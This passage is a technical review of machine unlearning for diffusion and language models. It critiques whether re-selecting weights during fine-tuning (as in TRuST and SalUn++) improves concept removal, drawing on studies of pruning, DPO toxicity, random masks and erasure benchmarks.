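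This looks more like spread than take-over. When the model received the original caption, no backup restored most of the images. They came back when a different input reached them through weights that the pruning had not removed.

A test with larger amounts of pruning supports this. Kowalczuk and colleagues increased the share of weights that Wanda deletes in the layers it searches:

| Weights deleted | Images recovered by the attack | FID |
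|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 16.86 |
| 2% | 54% | 18.17 |
| 3% | 32% | 20.37 |
| 5% | 8% | 25.53 |
| 10% | 1% | 37.34 |

Switching off a few neurons doesn't remove the memorised images, because they are spread across many. Switching off enough neurons does remove them, but it also damages much of what else the model generates, because other images depend on the same neurons. The damage is worst for related subjects. With paraphrases of the memorised captions as prompts, the FID between images generated before and after 10% pruning was 80.7.

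Repeating NeMo's search didn't stop the images from being recovered. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran five rounds in which they found new embeddings that recovered the images, used NeMo to locate the neurons behind them, and switched those off too. By the fourth round, this blocked essentially all of the embeddings used in that round's search, but new embeddings still recovered 99% of the images after the fifth. Re-selection might fail in the same way, although NeMo switches neurons off without any training. NeMo also searches only some of the value layers, so further rounds can't find anything stored elsewhere.

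Kowalczuk and colleagues also argue that memorisation can't be local because the two pruning methods select different weights. NeMo finds neurons in only four of the seven layers it searches, while Wanda finds weights in every layer it searches. This comparison is weak because NeMo searches cross-attention value matrices and Wanda searches feed-forward layers, so they couldn't have selected the same weights even if each image were stored in one place.

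A better comparison runs the same method on different inputs. The team made 100 embeddings that all produce the same image, ran each method on each embedding, and measured how much the selections overlapped. The measure divides the number of weights on both lists by the number on at least one, so two lists of eight with six in common score 6/10 = 0.6. Wanda scored below 0.6 in most layers. NeMo scored about 0.6 in the first layer, where it finds most of its neurons. It scored above 0.8 in the other layers, but layers where neither list has any neurons count as perfect agreement.

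These scores were about the same as the scores for 100 captions of different images. So knowing which units one input uses to produce an image doesn't help much in predicting which units another input will use. If the same is true of concepts, recomputing the mask from the same prompt, as TRuST does, may miss units that an unusual prompt could use. But concepts may behave differently, and Kowalczuk and colleagues treat removing them as a separate problem.

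Their own solution fine-tunes every weight. In each pass through the data, it searches for new embeddings that bring back the memorised images and trains the model to generate similar but not identical images. After five passes, the 50-step attack recovered only 2% of the images, and FID improved slightly to 13.61. A 100-step attack from random starting points still recovered 29%.

They conclude that removing memorised images requires changing the whole model. But unlike pruning, their method both changes every weight and trains against the attack. They didn't test the same training on only a small set of weights. They did try LoRA adapters, small add-on matrices that restrict the kind of change training can make, without success. That doesn't show whether the change must be spread across the model, because adapters can sit in many layers at once. Their method also keeps updating the inputs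 it trains on, while re-selection updates the choice of units.

### How much a few toxic neurons explain

Work on toxic language provides a more direct estimate of how much a short list of neurons can miss. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of replies so that the model favours the preferred reply in each pair. Earlier researchers had suggested that DPO reduces toxicity by dampening a few neurons that promote toxic words.

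Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) found in *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* that dampening toxic neurons explains only part of how DPO reduces toxicity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in a model's internal state that best separates toxic from harmless text. They measured how far each neuron's contribution moved along that direction during DPO. The dampened toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8% of the reduction along that direction.

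A later version of the work, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), measures the effect on the text itself. The team selected the 256 neurons that point most strongly in the toxic direction. They set those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and left everything else alone. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Original | After DPO | Only the 256 neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
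|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |

The rest of the reduction came from small changes throughout the models. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved in the less toxic direction, and the others moved the opposite way. When Yang and colleagues changed all the neurons that had moved in the less toxic direction, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B and came close to it in the other two models.

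Some of the helpful changes increased the activity of neurons that push the model away from toxic words. Switching those neurons off would remove that push. As in the toy case of the sum, fine-tuning can cancel a contribution that ablation leaves in place.

However, the 31.8% describes how DPO distributes its changes, not where the model stores toxicity. DPO can update every weight, and its loss discourages large departures from the original model, so it makes many small changes. A different edit might need far fewer neurons. For example, Pochinkov and Schoots stopped LLaMA 2 7B's toxic comments in their test by deleting only a tiny share of its neurons.

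### Repeated searches that widen the edit

A repeated search can improve results without finding any backups. Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *UnAct*, remove a class from an image classifier by weakening units over as many as 20 rounds. In the network ResNet-18, the units are 512 channels that feed directly into the final classification layer. Each round has three stages:

1. Run the forget images through the current model and rank the channels by their average activation.
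2. Select a fixed percentage from the top of the ranking.
3. Multiply the weights leading into and out of those channels by a number between 0 and 1.

A weakened channel falls in the ranking, so later rounds mostly select new ones. Muizz and colleagues conclude that repetition spreads the edit to more channels rather than further weakening the same ones. If each round selects 5% of the channels, four rounds can reach at most 20%, and they found that actual coverage was close to such limits when there were few rounds. With a looser cut-off, one round can be enough. The settings they chose for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, use only one round.

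In ResNet-18, the design of the network almost guarantees this result. The selected channels don't feed into one another, so weakening one can't change another's activation. Later rounds can only take the next channels in the original ranking, as in the case of 5, 4, 3 and 2, so a longer initial list would have contained the same channels.

The edit works by the usual measures. With all the forget images available, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes stayed within 1.15 points of a retrained model's. But Muizz and colleagues found that blocking the output for that class came as close to retraining as any method they tested. None of the methods removed the class from the features that feed the final layer.

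The same widening could explain some of the benefit of changing masks during fine-tuning. With the swaps that Li and colleagues use, the total edit can cover much more of the network than any one mask does. Comparing it with a fixed mask the size of a single one therefore doesn't separate the effect of wider coverage from the effect of re-selecting weights. A fairer comparison would use a fixed mask covering every weight selected during the run. If that mask removed the knowledge equally well, the timing of the selection wouldn't matter.

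### Whether other units take over

*The Hydra Effect* provides evidence that take-over can happen immediately, without retraining. The researchers gave a language model with 7 billion parameters prompts that require a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output for other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer contributed to the original answer.

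In the examples that *The Hydra Effect* describes in detail, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more after an earlier layer was ablated, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Later feed-forward layers normally lower the answer's score, and many of them also compensated by lowering it less. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

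The compensation was only partial. Because the ablations covered whole layers, they don't show that individual neurons have similar backups. They also don't show that layer 20 was dormant beforehand. If that layer already affected the answer, gradients computed in the intact model might have revealed it. The GPT-2 experiment by Gong and colleagues is closer to the toy case of the maximum, because the standard scores often didn't identify the backup heads until the primary heads were removed.

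Training can also move a concept to different neurons. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) describes an experiment on DistilBERT, a small language model with six layers. The neurons most associated with location names were originally in layers 5 and 6. After the researchers pruned the concept and retrained the model, it reappeared in later layers and also in layers 3 and 4. A list of neurons made before the retraining would have missed some of the concept's new locations.

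That experiment doesn't show how often this happens during unlearning, where the training works against the concept. It might still happen if the preservation loss rewards the model for rebuilding something similar. For example, a model trained to keep drawing wolves could recover features that are useful for dogs.

None of these studies examines a diffusion model while it forgets a concept. A direct test for TRuST would be to switch off the 14 dog units, repeat the search, and check what scores the newly selected units had in the intact model. Scores near zero would suggest that these units took over after the switch-off, while high scores would suggest that the concept was already spread across them.

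### What the drift figure measures

Mansi and colleagues illustrate the drift that motivates TRuST with a graph of SalUn's mask during fine-tuning. The graph shows how many units are selected at each step but not which ones, so we can't tell from it how much successive masks overlap.

The change in the number of units in a mask doesn't measure how much the mask's contents have changed. If a mask contains units 1, 2 and 3 at one step and units 4, 5 and 6 at the next, the count stays at three although every unit has changed. If it goes from units 1, 2 and 3 to units 1, 2, 3 and 4, the count changes but the original mask is still mostly right.

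The number of selected units can change even when their ranking stays the same. Suppose four gradients are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the threshold is fixed at 1.5, so the mask contains three units. If training halves all four gradients, they become 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the mask contains only two. SalUn's default threshold is the median, so recalculating it at each step would always select about half of the weights. The changing count therefore suggests that Mansi and colleagues used a different threshold or kept the original one fixed.

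Another of the paper's graphs shows that the number of units TRuST selects falls sharply with CIP and more gradually with CSR. Because TRuST's threshold is relative, halving all the gradients wouldn't change the count. The fall therefore shows that the spread of the gradients has changed, but again the graph doesn't show which units the mask contains.

To measure drift, the researchers would need to report the overlap between the first mask and each later one. They would also need to estimate how much of the difference is noise, by comparing two masks calculated from different batches of pictures on the same, unchanged model. If those two masks overlap by 60% and the masks from steps 1 and 50 do too, the apparent drift is probably sampling noise. If the masks from steps 1 and 50 overlap by only 10%, the influential units have probably changed.

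## Does it matter which weights are updated?

Even if the influential weights change during fine-tuning, tracking them helps only if it matters which weights a method updates. If updating randomly chosen weights works just as well, repeating the search during fine-tuning adds computing time with little benefit.

This doubt began with research on editing facts in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) questioned the practice of finding where a model stores a fact and then editing it there. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) raised the same question about removing knowledge. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) summarises both papers as finding that an edit's success doesn't depend causally on whether it targets the weights that localisation selects.

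Knowledge may still be stored in a particular place even when an edit elsewhere works, because fine-tuning some neurons can cancel what others contribute.

The choice of weights could still affect how much else the model loses, or how easily the removed knowledge comes back. Experiments disagree partly because they measure different effects.

### Random masks in place of SalUn's

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested SalUn's mask directly in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They trained image classifiers (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then made them forget one class at a time using SalUn's method of training on random wrong labels. They compared updating the half of the weights with the largest forget gradients, a random half, and every weight. All three versions used the same starting model, loss, learning rate and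 number of epochs.

All three versions completely stopped predicting the forgotten class. To find out whether the class was still recognisable inside the network, Habbati and colleagues averaged the network's internal features over five pictures of the class, then checked how many other pictures of the class they could identify by their closeness to that average:

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
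|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3% | 67.9% |
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of mask made no real difference. On CIFAR-100, the scores varied too much between classes to draw a firm conclusion. In a steadier test, which trains a simple classifier on the network's internal features, the three versions differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

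The CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence against localisation than it appears, because none of the three versions removed much from the features. The score was 94.3% before unlearning and stayed above 93% in every case. Training on random labels evidently leaves information about the class intact in the network, whichever mask is used. The choice of mask might matter more with a loss that did erase the class.

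The experiment also wasn't designed to measure collateral damage, and limiting that damage is a major reason to use a mask. Habbati and colleagues say they don't dispute SalUn's published results on what models output.

They attribute the equal scores to the gradients already being concentrated in the later layers before any mask is applied, so every mask changes the same part of the network. On CIFAR-10, about 92% of the total squared gradient falls in the last two of the network's four stages and its final layer.

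But that part also contains about 94% of the weights, judging by the paper's breakdown of the mask, so a gradient spread evenly over all the weights would look just as concentrated. SalUn's mask includes slightly less than half of the weights in the last stage and about two-thirds of those in the first two. A simpler explanation is that a random half of the network includes about half of every layer, which leaves plenty of weights to update in each one.

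SalUn's masks seem fairly specific to each class, although Habbati and colleagues conclude that SalUn selects much the same weights for every class. In their own results, the masks for two different CIFAR-10 classes share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% for two random halves. By contrast, SalUn's mask for a single class shares about 91% of its weights with a mask for the same class chosen by squared gradients. In this experiment, the masks' specificity to each class didn't affect how recognisable the class remained.

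The location of the updated weights can matter. In a further experiment, Habbati and colleagues froze the last stage and the final layer and trained only the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights. The models' accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%. But the class was much easier to find in the features on CIFAR-100, where the five-picture test identified 59% of it, compared with 25.5% after SalUn.

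Habbati and colleagues acknowledge that this also undermines the concentration explanation, because forgetting at the output doesn't require changing the later layers. Changing those layers doesn't erase the class either, since a simple classifier trained on the features could still identify it whichever layers were updated.

It's unclear how far this applies to TRuST. A random half of a network is far more likely to contain something useful than a random 4%, which is roughly the share TRuST selects if its units are parts of attention heads. Habbati and colleagues did try masks as small as 10% on three classes, and SalUn's mask and the random one still gave similar results on CIFAR-10. They didn't test diffusion models.

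### A random mask that did more damage

Shi and Wang (2026), in *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning*, found that a random mask did cost accuracy. Their method starts with the original model and a roughly unlearned version of it, then trains a curve that connects the two:

θ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_original + 2t(1 − t) θ_control + t² θ_unlearned

Training changes only the control weights, which set how the curve bends. The user then picks a point along the curve. At t = 0.5, each weight is the sum of a quarter of its original value, half of its control value and a quarter of its unlearned value.

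Their mask selects whole tensors, such as all the weights in one convolutional layer. It excludes the 10% of tensors that matter most to the retained data, then selects from the rest those that matter most to the forget set. This saves time because training can skip the gradients for the unselected tensors.

In a classifier that had to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, replacing the selected mask with a random 10% mask lowered accuracy at t = 0.5 by 3.44 percentage points on the retained data and 2.48 points on new pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures differed by only 1.32 points, so the selected mask seems to help mainly by preserving accuracy on other pictures.

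However, the selected mask may contain fewer weights than the random one. Shi and Wang score a tensor by dividing the length of its gradient vector by its number of weights. If all n weights in a tensor have gradients of size g, the length is g√n and the score is g/√n. A tensor with 100 weights therefore scores ten times as high as one with 10,000 weights and equally large gradients. This favours small tensors, whereas a random mask is more likely to include large ones, so the random mask might do more damage just because it changes more of the network. Repeating the comparison with equal numbers of individual weights would test this. It would also help to use several random masks, because the result could depend on which large tensors each mask includes.

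### Where a model looks up a fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the results depend on how researchers localise the knowledge. They agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, a common technique that swaps activations between runs of a model on intact and corrupted prompts to see which components affect the answer. In their experiments, editing the components found this way often worked no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worse.

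Their explanation is that a language model recalls a fact in two stages. When it reads an athlete's name, its earlier feed-forward layers look up facts about that person, including the sport. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Techniques that measure effects on the answer tend to find these later components. Editing them can block one way of extracting the fact while leaving it available to the model.

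To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, then selected the layers where accuracy rose sharply. This works when there are only three possible sports. For a more varied set of facts, they first identified the components that write the answer directly, then the feed-forward layers that contribute most to the answer through those components.

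They then fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They trained the same number of weights whether they edited the lookup layers, components chosen by causal tracing, or random components. When they asked about the same athletes in multiple-choice form, the models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer over 40% more often than the models edited elsewhere.

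Edits to the lookup layers were also harder to reverse. After retraining on the correct sports for half of the athletes, models edited in these layers recovered about 20% of the accuracy on the other half, compared with up to 63% for models edited in components chosen by causal tracing. This result comes from a single task, because on the others relearning was either too easy or too hard, whichever components the team edited.

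The choice of weights mattered much less when the model had to output "golf" for every athlete in one sport. The edit could then replace one answer with another at the extraction stage, without changing what the model looks up about each person.

This is the strongest evidence that the choice of weights matters, because the comparison keeps the training method and the number of trainable weights fixed. But the search requires prior knowledge of how models recall facts and some manual work, so it would be hard to repeat at every training step. In a related experiment, Guo and colleagues edited 64 facts in four batches of 16, partly so that different batches could use different locations. The edits were slightly more robust than those made all at once, but the experiment doesn't show whether the new locations or the smaller batches helped.

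The two-stage account raises a problem for TRuST, which also ranks units by their effect on the output, measured by how well the finished picture matches the prompt. If image generators similarly use some units to look up a concept and others to draw it, repeating this search could keep finding the drawing units and missing the lookup units. The problem may be smaller for TRuST because gradients reach every earlier unit that contributes to the picture. Nobody seems to have tested this.

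### A theoretical reason for a mask

*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests why ignoring weights with small gradients might help. When a method adds a forget loss to a retain loss, each weight's total gradient is the sum of the gradients from the two losses. If both gradients are sizeable but their sum is small, they must have opposite signs. Bai and colleagues prove that a small step on such a weight improves one loss and worsens the other.

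Suppose one weight has a forget gradient of 1.0 and a retain gradient of −0.9. They sum to 0.1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.01. This lowers the forget loss by about 0.01 but raises the retain loss by about 0.009. A second weight has gradients of 1.0 and 0.5, so it falls by 0.15, which lowers the forget loss by about 0.15 and the retain loss by about 0.075. Leaving the first weight unchanged would give up only a small reduction in the forget loss and avoid a nearly equal increase in the retain loss.

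Bai and colleagues use this to explain SalUn's success, but it doesn't quite fit. SalUn's original mask uses only the forget gradient, so it would keep the first weight. A large total also doesn't guarantee that the step lowers both losses. If the forget gradient is 1.0 and the retain gradient is −3.0, the total is −2.0, and the step lowers the retain loss but raises the forget loss. Dine and colleagues' masks can avoid both mistakes because they compare the two gradients directly, but this requires calculating them separately.

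The argument does give a reason to re-select neurons during fine-tuning. In a well-trained model, the gradient of the retain loss starts close to zero because training has already minimised that loss. Conflicts become more common once unlearning starts to damage retained knowledge, and a selection made at the start can't account for these later conflicts.

Bai and colleagues' own method, SSU, re-selects at every step, but it selects directions of change instead of individual weights. It uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's gradient matrix into these directions, then drops the weakest 30%. A single direction can involve every weight in a layer.

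Adding SSU to SalUn brought classifiers closer to retrained ones. The average difference from the retrained model fell from 1.21 to 1.10 percentage points when a model forgot a tenth of CIFAR-10, and from 3.91 to 3.21 when it forgot half. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, the difference fell from 7.40 to 5.35. However, accuracy on new Tiny-ImageNet pictures also fell, from 53.3% to 51.3%, further below the retrained model's 59.9%.

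These comparisons show that SSU as a whole can help. The main experiments don't compare it with dropping random patterns or with keeping the same patterns throughout, so they can't show whether the benefit comes from avoiding conflicts or from updating the selection.

### Knowledge placed in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores any given piece of knowledge, which is a basic difficulty for all this research. Comparing localisation techniques shows only whether they agree, and they could all be wrong. Boglioni and colleagues avoid this problem by deciding where the knowledge goes before the model learns it.

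They continued training two partly trained language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. When a model trained on text about someone in a group, a mask allowed only that group's weights to change. Ordinary text could update every weight, which helped preserve the model's general abilities.

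The forget set came from three of the groups, and the retain set came from the other three. Details about the people to be forgotten therefore went into a known 15% of the eligible weights, separate from the weights used for the people to be retained. Boglioni and colleagues also tried giving each group only 1% or 2% of the weights, but the models then memorised too little to be useful.

After unlearning, they measured how well the changes matched the true locations. They scored each weight's change in several ways, including by its size and by whether it reversed the original learning. They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask scored higher than one outside it. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They reported each method's best result.

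The table shows results for removing email addresses from the smaller model. The two middle columns give the share of the correct answer that the model still produced, measured in tokens:

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Localisation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

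AlphaEdit edits selected layers, MemFlex uses gradients to select parts of the model, and SimNPO fine-tunes without a mask. None did much better than chance at changing the right weights. The results were similar for the larger model and for birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licences.

OracleGrad is a test case rather than a practical method, because Boglioni and colleagues give it the true forget mask. Within that mask, it simply raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. It forgot far more than the other methods in this test and generally did less damage. On the larger model, removing email addresses with SimNPO lowered the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

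Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten details could be recovered by briefly training the edited models on other people's details. OracleGrad's models leaked the fewest of the forgotten email addresses, but SimNPO resisted recovery equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

These results suggest that knowing the right weights can help a great deal, but OracleGrad differs from the other methods in its loss as well as its mask. Boglioni and colleagues don't report results for the same loss with a random 15% mask or with no mask, so OracleGrad's advantage could come from the loss or the size of the mask rather than the choice of weights.

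The precision scores may also make existing methods look worse than they are. The forget weights are scattered at random, so every large part of the model contains roughly the same share of them. A method that selects whole layers therefore can't find them, even if it is good at finding knowledge in an ordinary model. Boglioni and colleagues also checked precision within the parts that AlphaEdit and MemFlex edit, and found no improvement. But the scattering makes the task unusually hard even there, because the gradients of all the weights leading into a neuron depend on the same error signal. If ordinary training organises knowledge by neuron, methods that select neurons could be more precise on ordinary models than on these.

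SimNPO calculates new gradients at every step and has no mask limiting which weights it updates, yet its changes hardly favour the weights that hold the knowledge. Re-selection could therefore still choose the wrong weights each time if it recalculates its mask from similar gradients.

### How much depends on the model

A mask can separate two kinds of knowledge only if the model represents them at least partly separately. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested how much this matters by varying the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

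Researchers trained six small language models on Wikipedia and later had them forget biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could change only these units. For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved units were switched off, so the model learned to work without them.

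The six models were trained with this method for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their steps. The larger the share, the more clearly their internal representations of biology differed from those of other topics.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods that used no information about the reserved units. They compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. With two of the methods, the most separated models suffered about a quarter as much damage on other topics as the ordinary model. With the third, the ordinary model suffered about 1.3 times as much damage as the most separated models, but the error ranges overlapped.

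The special training changes how much the topics overlap, but it also concentrates biology knowledge in a few units, which could itself make unlearning easier. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the models may have changed too.

Still, two of the three methods fine-tune the whole model, so a better-organised model can reduce the damage without any mask. An existing model's organisation therefore limits what re-selection can achieve. If the model uses the same units to draw both dogs and wolves, choosing those units at a different time won't separate the two.

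### The missing controls

To show that re-selection itself helps, an experiment has to keep the loss the same and change only the mask. Three comparisons would separate the possible explanations:

| Mask to compare with re-selection | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| The first mask, kept throughout | Whether changing the selection helps at all |
| A fixed mask of every unit that re-selection chose during the run | Whether the timing matters, or only the wider coverage |
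| A random mask of the same size, redrawn at every step | Whether the scores matter, or only the constant change |

Mansi and colleagues report none of these comparisons for TRuST. Comparing TRuST with SalUn can't replace them, because the two methods differ in their losses, scores and mask sizes as well as in when they choose the weights. Li and colleagues made the first of these comparisons for Sculpting Memory.

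The combined mask can make many more updates than TRuST in the same number of steps. Suppose TRuST selects 15 units at each of 110 steps, for a total of 1,650 unit updates across 60 different units. A fixed mask of all 60 would reach that total in about 28 steps, and would make four times as many updates over the full 110. It would be fairer to stop each version when it has forgotten the same amount, then compare the damage.

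The random mask should include the same number of units from each layer and each type of matrix as TRuST's mask does. Otherwise, a difference in results might come from which layers are updated, which mattered in Habbati and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers. The comparison would also need several runs, since a single sequence of random masks could be unusually good or bad.

If there are 384 units to choose from, a random mask that selects 15 at each step would also update most of them, reaching about 99% after 110 steps. If this worked as well as TRuST, the simplest explanation would be that small changes to many units are enough. Random selection would also be much faster, because it wouldn't need to generate pictures and calculate a CLIP gradient before every step.

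## Re-selection compared with a fixed mask and with one-shot edits

In the TRuST paper, Mansi and colleagues directly compare a fixed mask with a re-selected one only for SalUn. Their variant, SalUn++, recomputes SalUn's mask at every training step and still scores each weight by the error in the noise prediction. They did not test TRuST with a fixed mask.

### SalUn with a changing mask

Mansi and colleagues report the steps and hours for each method on one A100 graphics processor. Dividing one by the other gives the time per step:

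| Method | Steps | Hours | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 1,300 | 2 | 5.5 |
| SalUn++ | 900 | 6 | 24 |
| TRuST, CSR | 60 | 0.25 | 15 |
| TRuST, CIP | 100 | 0.72 | 26 |

Re-selection cut the number of steps by 31%, but each step took more than four times as long, so the run took three times as long. At 24 seconds per step, SalUn++ would have had to finish in 300 steps to match SalUn's two hours.

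Recomputing the mask less often might avoid most of this extra time. If rebuilding the mask accounts for all of the extra 18.5 seconds, rebuilding it every ten steps would cut a 900-step run to about 1 hour 50 minutes, slightly less than SalUn takes. Nobody has checked whether SalUn++ would still need only 900 steps on that schedule. But Sculpting Memory got its best results by swapping weights every 100 steps, so a new mask at every step may well be unnecessary.

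The changing mask also did less damage to related concepts, though Mansi and colleagues say TRuST reduced the damage much further. They show this in a graph of example results but give no table of scores. The changing mask may have done less damage partly because of its size. If SalUn++ keeps SalUn's original threshold while the gradients shrink, its mask gets smaller during training, and a smaller mask would limit the damage whichever weights it contained.

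So for SalUn, re-selection gave a moderate saving in steps and some reduction in damage, and cost four extra hours.

### Where TRuST's speed comes from

SalUn takes 1.4 times as many steps as SalUn++, which takes 9 to 15 times as many as TRuST. SalUn++ and TRuST both re-select at every step, so re-selection can't explain the difference between them. They differ in their scores, objectives and thresholds, and TRuST uses 350 images where SalUn++ uses 800.

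Re-selection may contribute more than a factor of 1.4 to TRuST, because SalUn's large mask leaves SalUn less to gain from updating the selection. Measuring TRuST's gain would require running it with its first mask frozen.

Mansi and colleagues conclude that the CLIP score and re-selection are both necessary for efficient erasure with little damage. They did not test the CLIP score with a fixed mask, so their results don't show that re-selection is necessary. The results suggest that something in TRuST other than re-selection matters a great deal.

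The paper's abstract also claims "up to 22× fewer fine-tuning steps than the state-of-the-art". That is the ratio of SalUn's 1,300 steps to CSR's 60. CoGFD, the earlier method for removing combinations of concepts, took 150 steps, 2.5 times as many as CSR. CoGFD also finished in half an hour, faster than CIP.

### Removing nudity from Stable Diffusion

The main results table in the TRuST paper compares methods for removing nudity. UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D both assume full access to the edited model. MACE is only partly a one-shot edit.

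| Method | I2P | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | Change in FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 17.9% | 98.9% | 79.7% | 0 |
| UCE | 10.3% | 66.7% | 43.0% | 1.28 |
| RECE | 6.4% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 1.03 |
| MACE | 2.3% | 14.6% | 17.6% | 0.09 |
| SalUn | 2.0% | 1.3% | – | 27.31 |
| TRuST, CSR | 0.13% | 0.46% | 1.75% | 0.030 |
| TRuST, CIP | 0.11% | 0.27% | 1.18% | 0.016 |

TRuST has the lowest attack rates and the smallest change in image quality. SalUn resists the attacks for which it has scores nearly as well, but its pictures are much worse. Mansi and colleagues contrast TRuST's image quality with SalUn's and point out that SalUn assumes the important neurons stay the same. But UCE and MACE don't re-select either, and their FID changes are far smaller than SalUn's, so the fixed mask is probably not the main reason for SalUn's poor pictures.

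FID can also miss damage, because it measures how far a model's pictures are from real ones, not how far they have moved from the original model's. This seems to have happened with MACE. Its FID barely changed, but its TIFA score on ordinary prompts fell from 0.813 to 0.711, so its pictures left out more of what the prompts described. UCE scored 0.805 and CIP 0.808. UCE preserves ordinary pictures about as well as TRuST by this measure, and MACE resists attacks fairly well, but of these methods only TRuST does both.

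### Problems with the comparison

Some of the leads that Mansi and colleagues claim are larger than their table supports. They state a lead of 14.33 percentage points on P4D, which is the gap between CIP and MACE. SalUn scores 1.3% on the same attack, so CIP's lead over SalUn is about one point. An earlier version of the table had no P4D score for SalUn, and the claim may be left over from that version. There's a reasonable case for ignoring SalUn because its pictures are so poor, but they should state that they are excluding it for that reason.

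TRuST's claimed lead of 18.52 points on UnlearnDiffAtk is over SAeUron, which scores 19.7% and works by suppressing features while the model runs. MACE scores 17.6%, so TRuST's lead over it is 16.4 points. On Ring-A-Bell, the claimed lead of 10.57 points is over SAFREE, a prompt filter, but MACE does better than SAFREE here too. These corrections are small, and TRuST is still well ahead on both attacks.

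A bigger concern is that Mansi and colleagues probably didn't run the competing methods themselves. *SAFREE* (2024), the paper that introduced the filter, reports the same attack rates for UCE and MACE on all three tests, and the only difference for RECE is 38.1% on P4D instead of 38.0%. Those experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whereas Mansi and colleagues say they tested TRuST on version 1.5. The two versions are similar, and the unedited models have nearly the same rates on I2P and P4D. But the unedited rate on UnlearnDiffAtk is 69.7% in one table and 79.7% in the other, so that test may not have been equally hard in both papers.

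Attack rates also vary a lot between papers. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduced RECE and tested it on 143 I2P prompts that produce especially explicit images. In that test, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against UCE 79.6% of the time and against RECE 65.5%. The TRuST table has the same 65.5% for RECE but 43.0% for UCE, which reverses their order. P4D's success rate against UCE was 80.3% in the RECE test and 66.7% in the TRuST table. A gap of a few points between methods therefore means little unless one team tested both in the same way.

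Even TRuST's own attack rates differ within the paper. In a separate test of numerical precision, Mansi and colleagues report rates for CIP at full precision of 0.83% on I2P and 4.9% on UnlearnDiffAtk, about eight and four times those in the main table. An attack rate of 4.9% is still much lower than MACE's 17.6%, so TRuST's advantage probably holds, but the main table's rates look optimistic.

The table also leaves out the most informative one-shot comparisons. UCE and RECE don't select neurons, so their results aren't evidence of how well a one-shot edit to carefully chosen neurons would work. SLUG and Selective Synaptic Dampening both select where to edit, but Mansi and colleagues give no attack rates for either, though they list both in their overview of earlier methods. They also don't include Sculpting Memory, the other method for image generators that re-selects weights during training.

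### What a few extra seconds can do

One-shot edits are hundreds of times faster than TRuST. The RECE paper reports running times of 1.2 seconds for UCE and 3.4 seconds for RECE on an RTX 3090, a cheaper graphics card than the A100. TRuST takes 15 minutes with CSR, about 750 times as long as UCE, and 43 minutes with CIP.

Smaller differences in run time are less reliable. The fine-tuning method ESD took 62 minutes in the RECE paper and about 75 minutes in *SAFREE*, but Mansi and colleagues report 2.5 hours on a faster card. CA, another fine-tuning method, took 23 minutes, 8 minutes and one hour in the same three papers. The teams presumably used different settings, so a two- or threefold difference in speed between fine-tuning methods doesn't mean much.

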